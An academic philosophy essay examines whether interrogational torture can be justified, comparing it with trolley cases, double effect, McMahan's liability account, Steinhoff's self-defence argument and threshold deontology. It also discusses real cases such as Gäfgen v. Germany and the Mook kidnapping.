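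Thomson's switch case is a problem for this view. A passer-by who does nothing lets the five die but doesn't kill them, so if killing one person is worse than letting five die, he must leave the switch alone. In 1985 Thomson thought it clear that he may throw the switch, but by 2008 she had decided that he may not. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that she was wrong to change her mind, and no solution to the trolley problem has won general agreement.

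A third explanation is that the man on the footbridge is used and the workman isn't. Thomson suggests testing this by asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just beforehand. He could at the switch, but not on the footbridge. She then challenges the explanation with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop before reaching them only because it hits a large man on the loop. The passer-by now needs the man's body to save the five, but Thomson doubts that an extra stretch of track could make turning the trolley wrong.

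Thomson's own proposal in 1985 was that we may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, provided that the steps we take to redirect it don't themselves infringe an important right of that person. Pushing someone off a bridge infringes such a right even if he lands unhurt, but moving a trolley to another track does not. Thomson admitted that it wasn't clear to her why redirecting a threat should have this special status.

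### Which case torture resembles

Suppose a terrorist will reveal his bomb's location only if his captors torture his child. The table compares this case with the trolley and hospital cases, and with Thomson's case of a surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor to give his organs to five dying patients.

| Case | Is the one person needed to save the others? | Is an existing threat redirected? | Do the steps themselves infringe an important right? | Usual verdict |
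|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | Yes | No | Permissible |
| Loop | Yes | Yes | No | Permissible, according to Thomson |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Hospital gas | No | No | No | Wrong |
| Surgeon | Yes | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Torturing the child | Yes | No | Yes | In dispute |

All three questions have the same answers for torturing the child as for the surgeon's case, and the opposite answers for the switch case. Accepting the loop case doesn't help justify the torture, because the passer-by in that case redirects a trolley that was already going to kill people. The captors, by contrast, create a new harm and rely on it to produce a confession.

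The difference is easier to see in a version of the switch case that replaces death with pain. Thomson thinks that if lethal fumes from a neighbouring building are drifting towards a room with five people in it, we may deflect them towards a room with one. Suppose the fumes cause hours of agony but don't kill. Deflecting them seems just as permissible, even though the person who does so knowingly causes an innocent stranger terrible pain. But he doesn't torture her. Her pain isn't what saves the five, and he would be glad if a gas mask protected her from it. An interrogator who tortures needs his victim's pain to get information, so if she felt nothing, he would have to find something that hurt more.

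A discussion below Pruss's blog post contains a smaller example of the same kind. Shooting a would-be murderer in the foot so that the pain will change his mind looks like torture, but shooting him in the foot so that he can't walk does not, even though the wound may be identical.

Foot applied her own principle to torture. If we could rescue either five people or one from a tyrant's torturers, we should rescue the five, but it doesn't follow that we should torture one person because the tyrant threatens to torture five if we refuse. Her principle, like the ban on torturing one gang member to stop five tortures, gives more weight to what we do than to what we fail to prevent.

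Defenders of double effect often have trouble saying exactly what an agent intends. A pilot who bombs a city to terrify its government into surrendering seems to intend the deaths of civilians. But as Jonathan Bennett pointed out, the pilot needs them only to *appear* dead until the surrender. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if agents intend only what is strictly necessary for their plans, the doctrine will condemn very little. Interrogational torture is one of the few acts it would still clearly condemn, because the pain itself is supposed to make the captive talk and an interrogator can't plausibly call it a side effect.

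This shows only that the switch case gives no reason to think torturing an innocent person is permissible, not that such torture is always wrong. Causing pain as a means is not always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a dentist who probes a patient's teeth and asks her to say where it hurts. The dentist deliberately uses pain to get information, but the pain is slight, the patient has agreed to it, and she is the one who benefits. Foot said she had not argued that we may never injure one person to help others, whatever the balance of good and evil.

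### Eliminative and opportunistic harming

The footbridge case is about an innocent bystander, while most defenders of torture have in mind someone who has caused the danger. Warren Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) draws a distinction that helps to separate the two. Quinn revised the doctrine of double effect so that it applies whenever an agent deliberately involves someone in his plans in a way that harms her, even if he doesn't strictly intend the harm. Quinn thought such acts are harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes.

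Within this class he distinguished two kinds of harming, which *Nonresponsible Killers* (McMahan 2018) quotes. Opportunistic agency "benefits from the presence of the victim", whereas eliminative agency "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". Both involve harm as a means. Shooting a man who is attacking you is eliminative, because you would have been just as safe if he had never turned up. Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley is opportunistic, because you need him there to stop it.

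By this standard, McMahan's rebels with the pain device harm their friend's torturer eliminatively, while captors who interrogate a bomber harm him opportunistically. The bomber's silence matters to the captors only because he has information they want to use, and removing him altogether would not help them, so the harm is still opportunistic even if they describe it as removing an obstacle.

Quinn's distinction makes interrogational torture harder to justify than the rebels' use of the device, other things being equal. But his version of double effect isn't absolute, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the objection. McMahan also denies that using someone always means treating him *merely* as a means. Suppose the captors would never torture anyone for a smaller gain, stop as soon as the prisoner speaks, and would accept a serious risk to themselves to spare him some of the pain. They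 are using him, but they also give weight to what happens to him. This is a good reply to the Kantian charge that torturers always treat their victims as mere tools, though few actual torturers behave this way.

Critics have also questioned the distinction. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects to Quinn's view that using people is wrong because of the agent's objectionable reasons. People can do permissible things for those reasons too. A passer-by might turn the trolley while regarding the workman as his to dispose of, and most of us would still think he was permitted to turn it. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) argues that the contrast between eliminating and using people isn't enough to explain why we may kill those who innocently threaten us. Both objections concern what the distinction can explain, and neither gives us reason to think that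 harming someone opportunistically is as easy to justify as harming him to stop an attack.

### The kidney stones and the safe

McMahan doubts that such distinctions matter much when the person harmed is culpable. In his two variants of the ticking bomb case, he assumes that the terrorist's responsibility for the bomb makes him liable to great suffering if that is the only way to save his victims.

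In one variant, agents have captured the terrorist, but before they can torture him a stone drops from each of his kidneys, causing as much pain as they would have inflicted. They have a painkiller that would end it, but refuse to give it to him until he tells them where the bomb is. In both this case and the standard one, the agents intend him to suffer so that he will talk. The cases are meant to differ only in whether the agents cause the agony or allow it to continue. If that difference mattered, some number of lives would be large enough to justify withholding the painkiller but too small to justify torture. McMahan finds this hard to believe. He gives the example of a woman who can stop a murderous attacker either by shooting him or by keeping quiet about a land mine in his path, and thinks she has no moral reason to prefer the mine.

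A critic could answer that the agents are breaching a duty to the prisoner as well as allowing him to suffer. He can't find his own doctor, so his captors owe him medical care, just as parents owe their children food. Foot observes that a man who starves his child to death is as much a murderer as one who uses poison. Because of this special duty, withholding the painkiller may be as bad as torture, even if, as Quinn argues in a companion paper, allowing harm is usually easier to justify than causing it.

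A fairer test would involve a stranger who owes the terrorist nothing. Suppose he finds the man doubled up in pain in the street and offers his own painkillers in exchange for the location of the bomb. That looks like a hard bargain, whereas finding the man in good health and giving him electric shocks until he talked would look like torture. Many people will think the bargain easier to justify, even though the man is guilty and suffers just as much in both cases. McMahan could say that both would be permissible with a bomb about to go off, but this doesn't show that they would be equally easy to justify when less was at stake.

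In the other variant, the terrorist has locked himself in a fortified room. The agents could break in and torture him, or they could cut open a safe next door that very probably contains a note of the bomb's location. The cutting tool makes a noise that will burst his eardrums, leaving him in excruciating pain for days and permanently deaf. This would be worse for him than the torture, and the two methods would take about as long and be about as likely to work. The agents act in both cases, but they intend his suffering if they torture him and merely foresee it if they cut open the safe. McMahan doubts that the torture is more objectionable, given that the terrorist is liable to be harmed.

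The strongest support for McMahan's view comes from the terrorist's own interest. If the agents choose the safe, he ends up deaf and in more pain so that they can avoid intending to hurt him. It is hard to see how this respects him.

But the two methods differ in more than the agents' intentions. The noise doesn't make the terrorist do anything, so it can't force him to betray his cause. Anyone who accepts Sussman's or Kramer's account of torture will think the noise lacks something important. The agents at the safe would also have no objection if he put in earplugs, while an interrogator would have to take them out. An interrogator has a motive to increase the pain for as long as the captive holds out, which is one of the main reasons to fear torture, and McMahan removes it by fixing both amounts of suffering in advance. Steinhoff, in *The Secret to the Success of the Doctrine of Double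 Effect*, blames biased framing for much of that doctrine's appeal, but examples meant to show that intention doesn't matter need to be matched just as carefully.

Suppose the person in the locked room is an innocent child who has overheard the location. Deafening her would be dreadful, but most people would surely find it easier to justify than torturing her, at least if the harms were equal. McMahan can accept this. In his 1994 paper he argues that some facts about a victim, which he calls *nullifiers*, cancel the usual significance of intending harm. They include consent, guilt and duty. Duty is why we may summon someone to serve on a jury even though it restricts her freedom. But it does little to justify the torture, because the terrorist has a duty to speak but no duty to be in agony. The case for torture therefore has to rest on his guilt. Guilt may well remove the special objection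 to shooting him, but that doesn't mean it removes the objection to every other way of using him, as the example of police who rape an attacker showed.

The safe case also raises a question about what counts as torture. Frances Kamm distinguishes acting *in order to* bring something about from acting *only because* it will happen. Suppose the agents think the safe is too dangerous to approach unless the noise leaves the terrorist in too much pain to shoot at them. They cut it open to get the paper, not to hurt him, but they wouldn't do it if it didn't hurt him. McMahan leaves open whether acting only because someone will be in pain can be torture. The agents' act seems closer to the rebels' use of the pain device than to interrogation, since the agents would be better off if the terrorist weren't there.

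### Torture and Trolleys

In *Torture and Trolleys* (*Moral Philosophy and Politics*, 2024), Jensen discusses what he calls philanthropic torture of a perpetrator, where the person tortured has set in motion great suffering for innocent people and could prevent it by cooperating. Here, he thinks, the intuition that torture is in some strong sense absolutely wrong conflicts with the intuition that harming a wrongdoer may be permissible if it prevents something at least as bad. He tries to accommodate both by holding that such torture is permissible on theoretical grounds but wrong on practical ones. He accepts that the practical ban will be only "mostly" or "likely" absolute, and thinks this is good enough.

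Trolley cases give limited support to the theoretical half of this view. If a man has sent a trolley towards five people and is now standing on the side track, turning it onto him is at least as easy to justify as turning it onto an innocent workman. But Jensen's cases depend on the perpetrator's cooperation. A closer comparison would be a man who started the trolley and knows the code for its brakes, and whom you hurt until he tells you. You need him there and use his pain to save the five, so the case is more like the footbridge than the switch. If hurting him still seems permissible, the reason must be that he started the trolley, whereas nobody on the track or the bridge in the standard cases has done anything wrong.

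The comparison is more useful to the practical side of the debate, because it shows how unusual the certainty in trolley cases is. Foot points out that in real life the man on the side track might escape, while turning the tram would certainly spare the five. In an interrogation, however, the captive's suffering is certain, because the method requires it, and the rescue is only a possibility. Someone who would readily turn a trolley therefore has a reason to hesitate over torture, even if the same number of people would be harmed and saved.

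It is less clear that Jensen accounts for the intuition that torture is absolutely wrong. People who have this intuition don't usually mean that torture nearly always turns out badly, and they would object even if the captors knew all the facts. Jensen's view forbids torture in almost every real case, but for a reason that many of them would reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the opponents of torture in emergencies, which is true of his practical conclusion, but in theory he agrees with defenders of such torture that a perpetrator may be tortured to save his victims.

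## Torturing the person responsible for the threat

A man who starts a runaway trolley and refuses to give the code for its brakes differs from everyone on the track because the danger is his fault. Defenders of torture often overlook this kind of difference and cite the number of people in the threatened city, which McMahan thinks is the wrong explanation. He tests it with a case that has only one victim. A captured terrorist has ordered his subordinates to torture an innocent person at a secret location. His captors can stop them only by torturing him until he reveals the location, and they will have to hurt him more than his subordinates would hurt their victim. McMahan thinks torturing him is still permissible. If he is right, the justification can't be that torture prevents more suffering than it causes, because here it causes more.

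### Who should bear the harm

McMahan's explanation is that the terrorist is liable. The argument goes like this:

1. The terrorist has wrongly and freely made it unavoidable that either he or an innocent person will suffer.
2. When someone is responsible for making harm unavoidable, justice assigns the harm to him, as long as harming him is a necessary and proportionate way of protecting the innocent.
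3. He has then forfeited his right not to be harmed for that purpose, so harming him does not wrong him.
4. People can forfeit the right not to be tortured, just as they can forfeit the right not to be killed.
5. Torturing the terrorist is a necessary and proportionate way of protecting his victim.
6. So his captors may torture him.

The second premise is familiar from self-defence. A woman may kill two men who are trying to murder her if she has no other way to stop them, even though two deaths are worse than one. McMahan calls this preventive justice and compares it with the law of compensation, which moves the cost of an accident from the injured person to whoever was at fault.

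Liability is different from desert. If a man deserves to suffer, his suffering is good in itself, even if it helps nobody. A man is liable to be harmed only if harming him helps to protect someone, so captors who find the victim some other way may not torture the terrorist. The argument also doesn't justify torturing his child, who has forfeited no rights. McMahan thinks it would be wrong to torture the child to save one other person from torture, even if that torture would be worse.

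### From killing a poisoner to torturing one

Steinhoff reaches a similar conclusion from the right of self-defence, which he takes to include defending other people. His argument, as Lang and Gregory Fried present it, has these steps:

1. People may use force against a wrongful attacker if the danger is imminent, the force is necessary, and the harm to him is not grossly out of proportion.
2. An attack lasts until the final moment at which the attacker could still prevent its intended effect.
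3. So a captive who could still save his victims, and refuses, is still attacking them.
4. Killing an attacker is sometimes proportionate, and some torture is less harmful than death.
5. So torturing such a captive is permissible when nothing else will save his victims.

Lang examines the argument through four cases. He borrows the first two from James Griffin and adds the other two as extensions of them.

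| Case | What the poisoner has done | Who responds | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning 1 | Is about to poison someone | The intended victim | Kills the poisoner |
| Poisoning 2 | Has given the poison and has the antidote | The victim | Tortures him until he hands it over |
| Poisoning 3 | Is about to poison someone | A third person | Kills the poisoner |
| Poisoning 4 | Has given the poison and has the antidote | A third person | Tortures him until he hands it over |

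Nearly everyone accepts that Poisoning 1 is permissible. If we may defend other people as we defend ourselves, Poisoning 3 is permissible too, and Poisoning 4 is permissible if Poisoning 2 is. Poisoning 4 is effectively interrogational torture, so the crucial step is from Poisoning 1 to Poisoning 2.

Lang finds three claims behind that step. The Analogy Claim is that the two cases have the same moral structure, because in each an innocent person does what is necessary to defeat a guilty person's attack. The Relative Harm Claim is that killing someone is often more harmful than torturing him. Steinhoff supports this with an example in which a dictator orders a prisoner either to torture one of ten other prisoners for two hours or to kill one. He thinks the prisoner should clearly choose torture. The Permissibility Claim is that if an act is permissible, a less harmful act is permissible too,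 unless the two differ in some other morally important way.

An opponent of torture can reject the first claim and accept the other two. Lang imagines her objecting that Steinhoff compares the circumstances of killing and torture but ignores the nature of the acts themselves. On this view, circumstances that permit someone to kill don't automatically permit them to torture.

In McMahan's own poisoning case, a victim who has already swallowed a slow poison kills the poisoner to take the antidote from him. McMahan thinks this counts as self-defence, but that killing an uninvolved person who happened to own the only antidote would not. If she may kill the poisoner at this stage, the fact that he has already acted can't be what makes Poisoning 2 wrong. The remaining difference is that she kills the poisoner and then takes the antidote, whereas in Poisoning 2 he is hurt until he gives it up.

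### Whether a captive is still attacking

Whitley Kaufman, a critic of the self-defence argument, thinks that a captured bomber is at most a culpable bystander, someone who did something terrible but is no longer doing it. Steinhoff replies that the bomber is still carrying out his attack as long as he can stop the explosion and refuses to. Miller similarly argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the terrorist is completing a murder he began with others, because his silence keeps the police from preventing it.

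This stretches the word "attack". A bomber who has gone home could still telephone a warning, but it would be odd to say that he is attacking people across the city while he sits there. The word suits a kidnapper much better, because he wrongs the child for as long as he keeps her locked up. Kaufman agrees that a kidnapper is an aggressor the whole time he holds his hostage.

In McMahan's view, people become liable through their responsibility for a wrongful threat, whether they created it a minute ago or are creating it now, so he doesn't need to settle what counts as an attack. If liability required an ongoing attack, a terrorist could gain immunity by hiding his bomb. His enemies could use a long-range pain device to stop him from planting it, but they could not hurt him afterwards, even if much less pain would then be enough to save everyone. McMahan finds this untenable. He adds that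 past wrongdoing can be a firmer basis for liability than an attack in progress, because an attacker may still change his mind, whereas there may be no doubt about what someone has already done.

This is a good reason to reject the view that only present attackers can be liable. It also weakens Shue's objection that a torture victim is defenceless. If the terrorist broke free and killed his captors to escape the pain, he could not claim self-defence and would be guilty of their murders as well as the others. McMahan concludes that in this case it is good that he can't defend himself. That seems right when the man's guilt is certain, but it doesn't apply to an innocent prisoner, who is just as helpless.

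Imminence seems to matter mainly as evidence that force is necessary. A threat that is weeks away usually leaves time to try something else, so force is usually not yet necessary. But suppose a bomb will explode in a month, and the only person who knows where it is will die of an illness tonight. If torture would be permissible an hour before the explosion, it is hard to see why it would be wrong tonight.

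### Force that works through a choice

Shooting an attacker can stop him whether or not he wants to stop. Pain can too. In McMahan's island case, rebels on the shore use a device to keep a government agent in helpless agony until they can reach the friend he is torturing. But the pain an interrogator inflicts works only if the captive decides to speak. Kaufman thinks this makes interrogational torture instrumental rather than defensive. He argues that self-defence allows us to ward off harm but has never allowed us to use even a guilty attacker as a means of escaping it.

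McMahan mentions a variation on the island case that falls between the two. The rebels could use the device briefly, turn it off, and threaten to turn it on again if the agent goes back to hurting their friend. The pain would then stop him by influencing his choice, because he would be able to continue and would decide not to. But he would suffer for a few minutes instead of an hour. If the rebels may disable him for the whole hour, they can hardly be wrong to choose the method that hurts him less and leaves him more control over himself.

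So pain that works through someone's choice is not always harder to justify than pain that disables him. But the threat only makes the agent refrain from doing something, while an interrogator makes his captive do something, a difference Matthew Kramer would stress. This difference seems less important when the captive already has a duty to do what the interrogator demands, but a duty to speak doesn't by itself entitle anyone to use pain to get the answer.

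Kaufman then argues that if instrumental force were permissible, it would not matter whom the captors tortured, since the terrorist's wife or child might serve just as well. Lang rejects this inference, because using someone can be permissible only because that person is liable. But he thinks Kaufman has found a flaw in the Analogy Claim. Torturing the poisoner is eliminative, because it removes a threat he poses, and also opportunistic, because it exploits his presence. If the poisoner kept fainting or seemed about to die, the torturer would have a reason to revive him, whereas someone who kills in self-defence has no use for his attacker.

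Lang then argues that this second element brings defensive torture close to punishment. The poisoner becomes liable to torture only because of what he has already done, and hardly anyone thinks torture is an acceptable punishment.

The comparison with punishment is not convincing. A driver who has to compensate his victim also bears a cost because of what he did, but he is not being punished. Similarly, the poisoner's torturer has no reason to continue once he has the antidote. Lang is more convincing when he says that the comparison with killing can't settle the matter alone. The Permissibility Claim applies only if there is no further important moral difference between the acts, and using a person may be such a difference.

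The objection that torture uses a person is not always decisive. Suppose the police can disarm a bomb only with the bomber's thumbprint, and they break his wrist while forcing his hand onto a scanner. They use his body, but they surely do nothing wrong if they have no gentler way to get the print. A guilty person can therefore be liable to harmful use. An opponent of torture has to show why using a person's will is worse than using his hand. Sussman tries to do this with his account of forced self-betrayal, but he has to explain why the bomber's will deserves more protection than his victims' lives when he is using it to kill them.

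### Whether anyone can forfeit the right

Some rights may be impossible to forfeit. Hardly anyone believes that an attacker can lose his right not to be raped by the police, and an opponent of torture might say the same of the right not to be tortured. On this view, torture could be justified only as the lesser evil, and it would still wrong the victim.

McMahan replies that a person forfeits a right only against certain people, in certain ways and for certain reasons. The terrorist keeps his right not to be tortured for revenge, for amusement or as a warning to others, and he can regain the rest of his protection by speaking. On this view, a prisoner who is liable to torture does not become an outlaw whom anyone may treat as they like, but this doesn't prove that the right against torture can be forfeited. The main evidence that it can is our reaction to cases, and people who think an attacker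 can never forfeit the right not to be raped may react to torture in the same way.

McMahan's theory also has an odd consequence. He holds that nobody is liable to a harm that does nothing to avert a threat. Suppose one terrorist would talk after an hour of torture, while another, just as guilty, would die before revealing anything. The first is liable to be tortured, but the second keeps his right not to be, because he is more committed to mass murder. His captors also can't know which kind of terrorist they have until they have tortured him.

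Steinhoff avoids this result because he doesn't think defensive force needs a good chance of success. A woman who has only a sharp pencil to resist a rapist may use it, even if it probably won't stop him. That is clearly true, but most interrogations are different. She can see who is attacking her and is unsure only whether the pencil will work. Torture often fails because the captive doesn't know the answer, possibly because he has done nothing.

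### Accomplices, bystanders and the wrong man

McMahan extends liability to an accomplice who did not plant the bomb but knows where it is and refuses to say. That refusal makes the accomplice, too, responsible for forcing the captors to choose between torturing him and letting innocent people die.

But a bystander who refuses to speak seems to force the same choice. Suppose a neighbour saw the terrorist hide the bomb and won't tell the police because he dislikes them. He had no part in the plot, but his silence is wrong and people will die because of it. Miller says the terrorist differs from such a bystander, and from someone who has put lives at risk by accident, because the terrorist is still carrying out a murder. McMahan's case of the uninvolved owner of the antidote suggests the same distinction. If refusing to rescue people made someone liable to torture, refusing to donate a kidney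 might too, and the argument would no longer be limited to attackers. The better view is that an accomplice's liability comes mainly from his part in the plot. The neighbour may be liable to much milder treatment, such as arrest, but torturing him would need a lesser-evil justification.

A more common problem is that captors can be mistaken about their captive, and McMahan compares two such mistakes. In the first, captors know that an attack is coming and torture an innocent man who, on their evidence, is probably one of the terrorists. In the second, captors have reliable videos of their captive throwing a grenade into a school bus, and they caught him walking into a restaurant with bombs under his coat. They also have good evidence that his group is planning another attack, but it isn't. Neither man was liable, since torturing him could not have saved anyone. McMahan thinks that the first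 man has suffered a far graver wrong. The second brought suspicion on himself through his own crimes, and he can't expect his captors to believe him when he says he knows nothing.

The second man plausibly has the weaker complaint, but McMahan's main reason for denying the terrorist a complaint doesn't apply to him. The terrorist can end his pain by revealing where the bomb is, which he ought to do anyway. The second man knows of no plot, so he has nothing to reveal, however guilty he is of other things, and he may suffer until his captors decide to stop.

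In an interview with the HKU Bulletin (2014), Steinhoff said that torturing a child's kidnapper violates no right, and that objections about whether the police have the right man therefore lose much of their weight. His argument holds only if they do have the right man. An innocent prisoner is not attacking anyone, and torturing him violates his rights however reasonable the mistake was. McMahan replies more carefully that all defensive force risks harming someone who is not liable, and that the risk is much greater for torture but not different in kind. Even so, a difference of degree can be large enough to make one practice defensible and another not.

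The self-defence argument may also permit more torture than its defenders expect. Fried points out that the people who could reveal a coming attack in wartime include field officers, political leaders and weapons scientists. Steinhoff himself accepts that it could be right to torture someone responsible for an indiscriminate bombing campaign to avert it. Fried argues that if captured commanders in an unjust war still count as attackers, it could be permissible to torture hundreds or thousands of people. Steinhoff could answer that torturing one officer is seldom necessary to stop a particular attack, since most prisoners know only fragments of the plan. That would exclude many of these cases, but how much torture is permissible would then depend on military circumstances, not on how rare kidnappings are.

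### The threat to Magnus Gäfgen

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) concerns Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt who lured an eleven-year-old boy to his flat in September 2002 and suffocated him. He hid the body under a jetty at a pond about an hour's drive away and demanded a million euros from the boy's parents. The police watched Gäfgen collect the ransom, arrested him that afternoon, and found half the money and a note about the crime in his flat. He told them that two other men were holding the boy in a hut by a lake.

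Early the next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain and to have it inflicted if the threat failed. The officer told Gäfgen that a specialist was on his way. After about ten minutes Gäfgen revealed where the body was, so nobody carried out the threat. In a note for the police file that day, Daschner wrote that he had believed the boy, if still alive, was in great danger from cold and lack of food.

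Gäfgen was not liable by McMahan's standard, because the boy was already dead and nothing could have saved him. But he closely resembles the man with the grenade. His own crime and lies gave the police reason to think the boy might be alive, and unlike that man, he could end the danger to himself by telling the truth. If the police had no other way to find out, it is hard to see what grounds he had to object to the threat.

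The police may have had another way to find the boy. Daschner first gave his order on the evening of the arrest, and the heads of department working on the case repeatedly opposed it. They wanted to question Gäfgen further and to confront him with the boy's family. Daschner could reply that a freezing child might not survive the delay, and nobody knows whether a confrontation would have worked. But the argument from self-defence requires force to be necessary, and the senior investigators thought they had other options left.

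A Frankfurt court sentenced Gäfgen to life imprisonment for murder. In December 2004 it also convicted the officer of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to commit it. It rejected the defences of necessity and of defending another person, holding that human dignity allows no exceptions and no balancing of interests. Both men received very light sentences, a caution and a suspended fine of 3,600 euros for the officer and 10,800 euros for Daschner. The court accepted that they were exhausted, under extreme pressure and concerned only to save the boy, but it counted against Daschner that he had not acted on impulse.

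In 2010 the European Court's Grand Chamber ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment but not cruel enough to be torture. Lutz Oette, in *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights*, criticises the judges for giving weight to the lack of evidence of lasting psychological harm. His criticism is fair, since later recovery doesn't make agony milder. According to the ECHR Blog's *Gafgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010), the court divided eleven to six. It held that Gäfgen was still the victim of a violation because, according to a summary by the European Court of Human Rights, Germany had neither compensated him nor punished the officers adequately. But it found his trial fair. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment* notes that the German courts had excluded the confessions he made because of the threat, but not the physical evidence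 those confessions led to.

The Grand Chamber accepted that the officers were trying to save a child, but held that the right not to suffer torture or inhuman treatment is "absolute, inalienable", and that neither a person's conduct nor a threat to someone's life affects it. Refusing to balance the kidnapper's right against the child's life excludes lesser-evil justifications, but not the liability argument that he no longer has the right. The court excluded that argument too by making his conduct irrelevant. This settles the law of the Convention, but it gives little reason to think that a kidnapper cannot morally forfeit his protection.

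### The Mook kidnapping and the stolen car

In the Mook case of 1988, a kidnapper had shut a child in a wooden box. German police beat the kidnapper until he told them where the box was, and they rescued the child. Fried, who otherwise opposes torture, treats the beating as torture for the sake of argument and admits that the case troubles him.

The case fits the argument from self-defence better than almost any invented example. The police had the right man, he was wronging the child for as long as the child stayed in the box, and he could have ended the beating at once. Lang reports that Steinhoff regards slow suffocation in a box as itself torture. If so, the police inflicted one kind of torture to stop another, so there is no need to compare torture with death.

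The Gäfgen case shows the danger of relying too much on the outcome. In both that case and the Mook case, the police had a guilty man and a missing child, and they couldn't be sure whether the child was alive. A defence of the officers in the Mook case therefore has to rest on what they knew before the rescue. That defence is still strong if they had really run out of other methods.

The third case is Miller's example of the Australian police who beat a car thief to find a child. John Blackler, the former officer who supplied the example, gives details that affect the argument. The boy was three years old, the temperature was about 38 degrees, and the police caught the thief at a railway station after he had abandoned the car. They warned him that the boy could be dead or brain-damaged within twenty minutes. They offered him a minor charge if he spoke and threatened him with manslaughter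 if the child died. When he still denied the theft, an officer cuffed him on the ear, he got up to fight, and the police began to beat him. They found the boy alive, but dehydrated and too weak to cry.

Miller defends the beating, arguing that the police reasonably believed the danger was imminent, nothing else would work and the beating would probably save an innocent life, and that they knew the thief had caused the danger and was refusing to end it.

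However, the thief was much less culpable than a terrorist. He presumably didn't intend to take a child, and he may have abandoned the car because he noticed the boy. His worst act was to stay silent after the police had explained the danger. McMahan thinks that liability depends on how responsible a person is, but he also describes a justification that combines liability with the lesser evil. Suppose that saving the boy requires inflicting 100 units of suffering on the thief, who is liable to only 80. The police could justify the other 20 as the lesser evil, because a child's life matters far more than that much suffering. If this is right, the police may have acted permissibly and still have wronged the thief to some extent.

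The weakest part of the case is the claim that the beating was necessary. The questioning began only about twenty minutes after the theft. In that time the thief had driven off, left the car, reached the railway station and been taken to the police station under arrest, so the car can't have been far from where he was caught. Blackler doesn't mention a search, and a dozen officers checking nearby streets might have found the car. They might also have missed it, and the police could have searched while they questioned him. But if there was a good chance of finding the boy in time without the beating, the thief's guilt did not make him liable to it.

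## Prohibitions that give way when enough is at stake

A terrorist's small child has done nothing to forfeit her rights, so the argument from liability can't justify torturing her to make her father talk. Many people would still accept torturing her if nothing else could save a whole city, but not to save only two or three people. This makes them threshold deontologists about torture.

Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, defended a view close to this during the Vietnam War. He distinguishes utilitarianism, which is concerned with what will happen, from absolutism, which is concerned with what one is doing. An official who believes that torturing a prisoner would prevent a disaster may feel the force of both. Nagel thinks the official should obey the absolutist restriction unless the reasons for breaking it are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain".

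The legal philosopher Michael Moore adopted threshold deontology more explicitly in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989). He was responding to an Israeli commission that had largely defended the interrogation methods of the country's General Security Service on legal and moral grounds. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) summarises Moore's position as holding that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that the torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if the number is large enough.

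### The rule

Suppose that torturing someone who has neither waived nor forfeited her right would do an amount of harm *h* and prevent an amount *H*. If nothing else is at stake, the main positions are these:

- Consequentialists permit the torture whenever *H* is greater than *h*.
- Threshold deontologists permit it only when *H* reaches a threshold *T*, which is much greater than *h*.
- Absolutists forbid it however great *H* is.

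In McMahan's example of torturing one innocent person for 100 minutes to spare another 101 minutes, *H* exceeds *h* by one minute, which is enough for a consequentialist. If *T* were ten times *h*, the torture would have to prevent at least 1,000 minutes of similar suffering. McMahan gives no ratio, but he says the difference must be substantial. For example, the torture might spare someone a much worse and longer ordeal, or spare each of a larger number of people 100 minutes of torture. We can't tell from the ticking bomb case which view someone holds because, as McMahan points out, its stakes are high enough for both views to permit torture.

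The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes a fixed threshold from one that rises with the seriousness of the wrong. With a rising threshold, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The rising threshold is much better, because a fixed one would require as great a disaster to justify ten minutes of torture as ten years. A rising threshold also avoids the sudden jump that absolutists face between harsh treatment and torture, because the gain needed to justify an act increases gradually with the pain it causes.

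### What the victim is still owed

In McMahan's case, one innocent person is tortured for a year to spare a billion others the same. Their claims override his right not to be tortured, but they don't cancel it. Like the bystander knocked over in the rush to save an infant, he is owed an apology, as well as care and compensation for as long as he needs them, though nothing can fully make up for a year of torture. A threshold deontologist can say that the compensation is owed to him in particular, while a consequentialist might support it only if the money wouldn't do more good elsewhere.

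Nagel goes further, accepting that extreme circumstances may leave a person no choice but to do something terrible, but denying that the person can then claim a justification: "It does not become all right." He tentatively suggests that this is because we should be able to justify our treatment of a person to that person. A rescuer at a fire can tell someone he leaves behind that he has to save the others. Nagel thinks an interrogator can't say anything comparable to a prisoner he is torturing to get the names of the prisoner's confederates. In Nagel's view, telling the prisoner about the lives at stake, as a utilitarian would, is a justification to the world at large. He suggests that treating someone horribly puts you in a special relation to that person, which you may have to defend by pointing to something about him.

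This is a good account of what is wrong with torturing the child, or the one person whose suffering spares a billion. It is less convincing for a bomber. His captors can tell him that he planted the bomb and that the pain will stop when he says where it is, and both of these reasons are about him. Nagel could answer that hostility should be directed at whatever makes someone dangerous, not at his general vulnerability as a human being. For this reason, he condemns weapons designed to torture soldiers rather than merely stop them. But the captors want to know where the bomb is, and the bomber's refusal to tell them is a large part of what makes him dangerous.

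Moore holds that torture is right once the stakes are high enough, whereas Nagel suspects that in some situations every available course may be wrong, including refusing to torture. He sees no contradiction in this, although it conflicts with the principle that if we ought to do something, we can do it.

### Where the threshold lies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why the threshold for torturing an innocent person should be, say, 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. If it is 1,000, captors must let 999 people die rather than torture a child, but may torture the child to save 1,000. It is hard to see how one more life could make such a difference.

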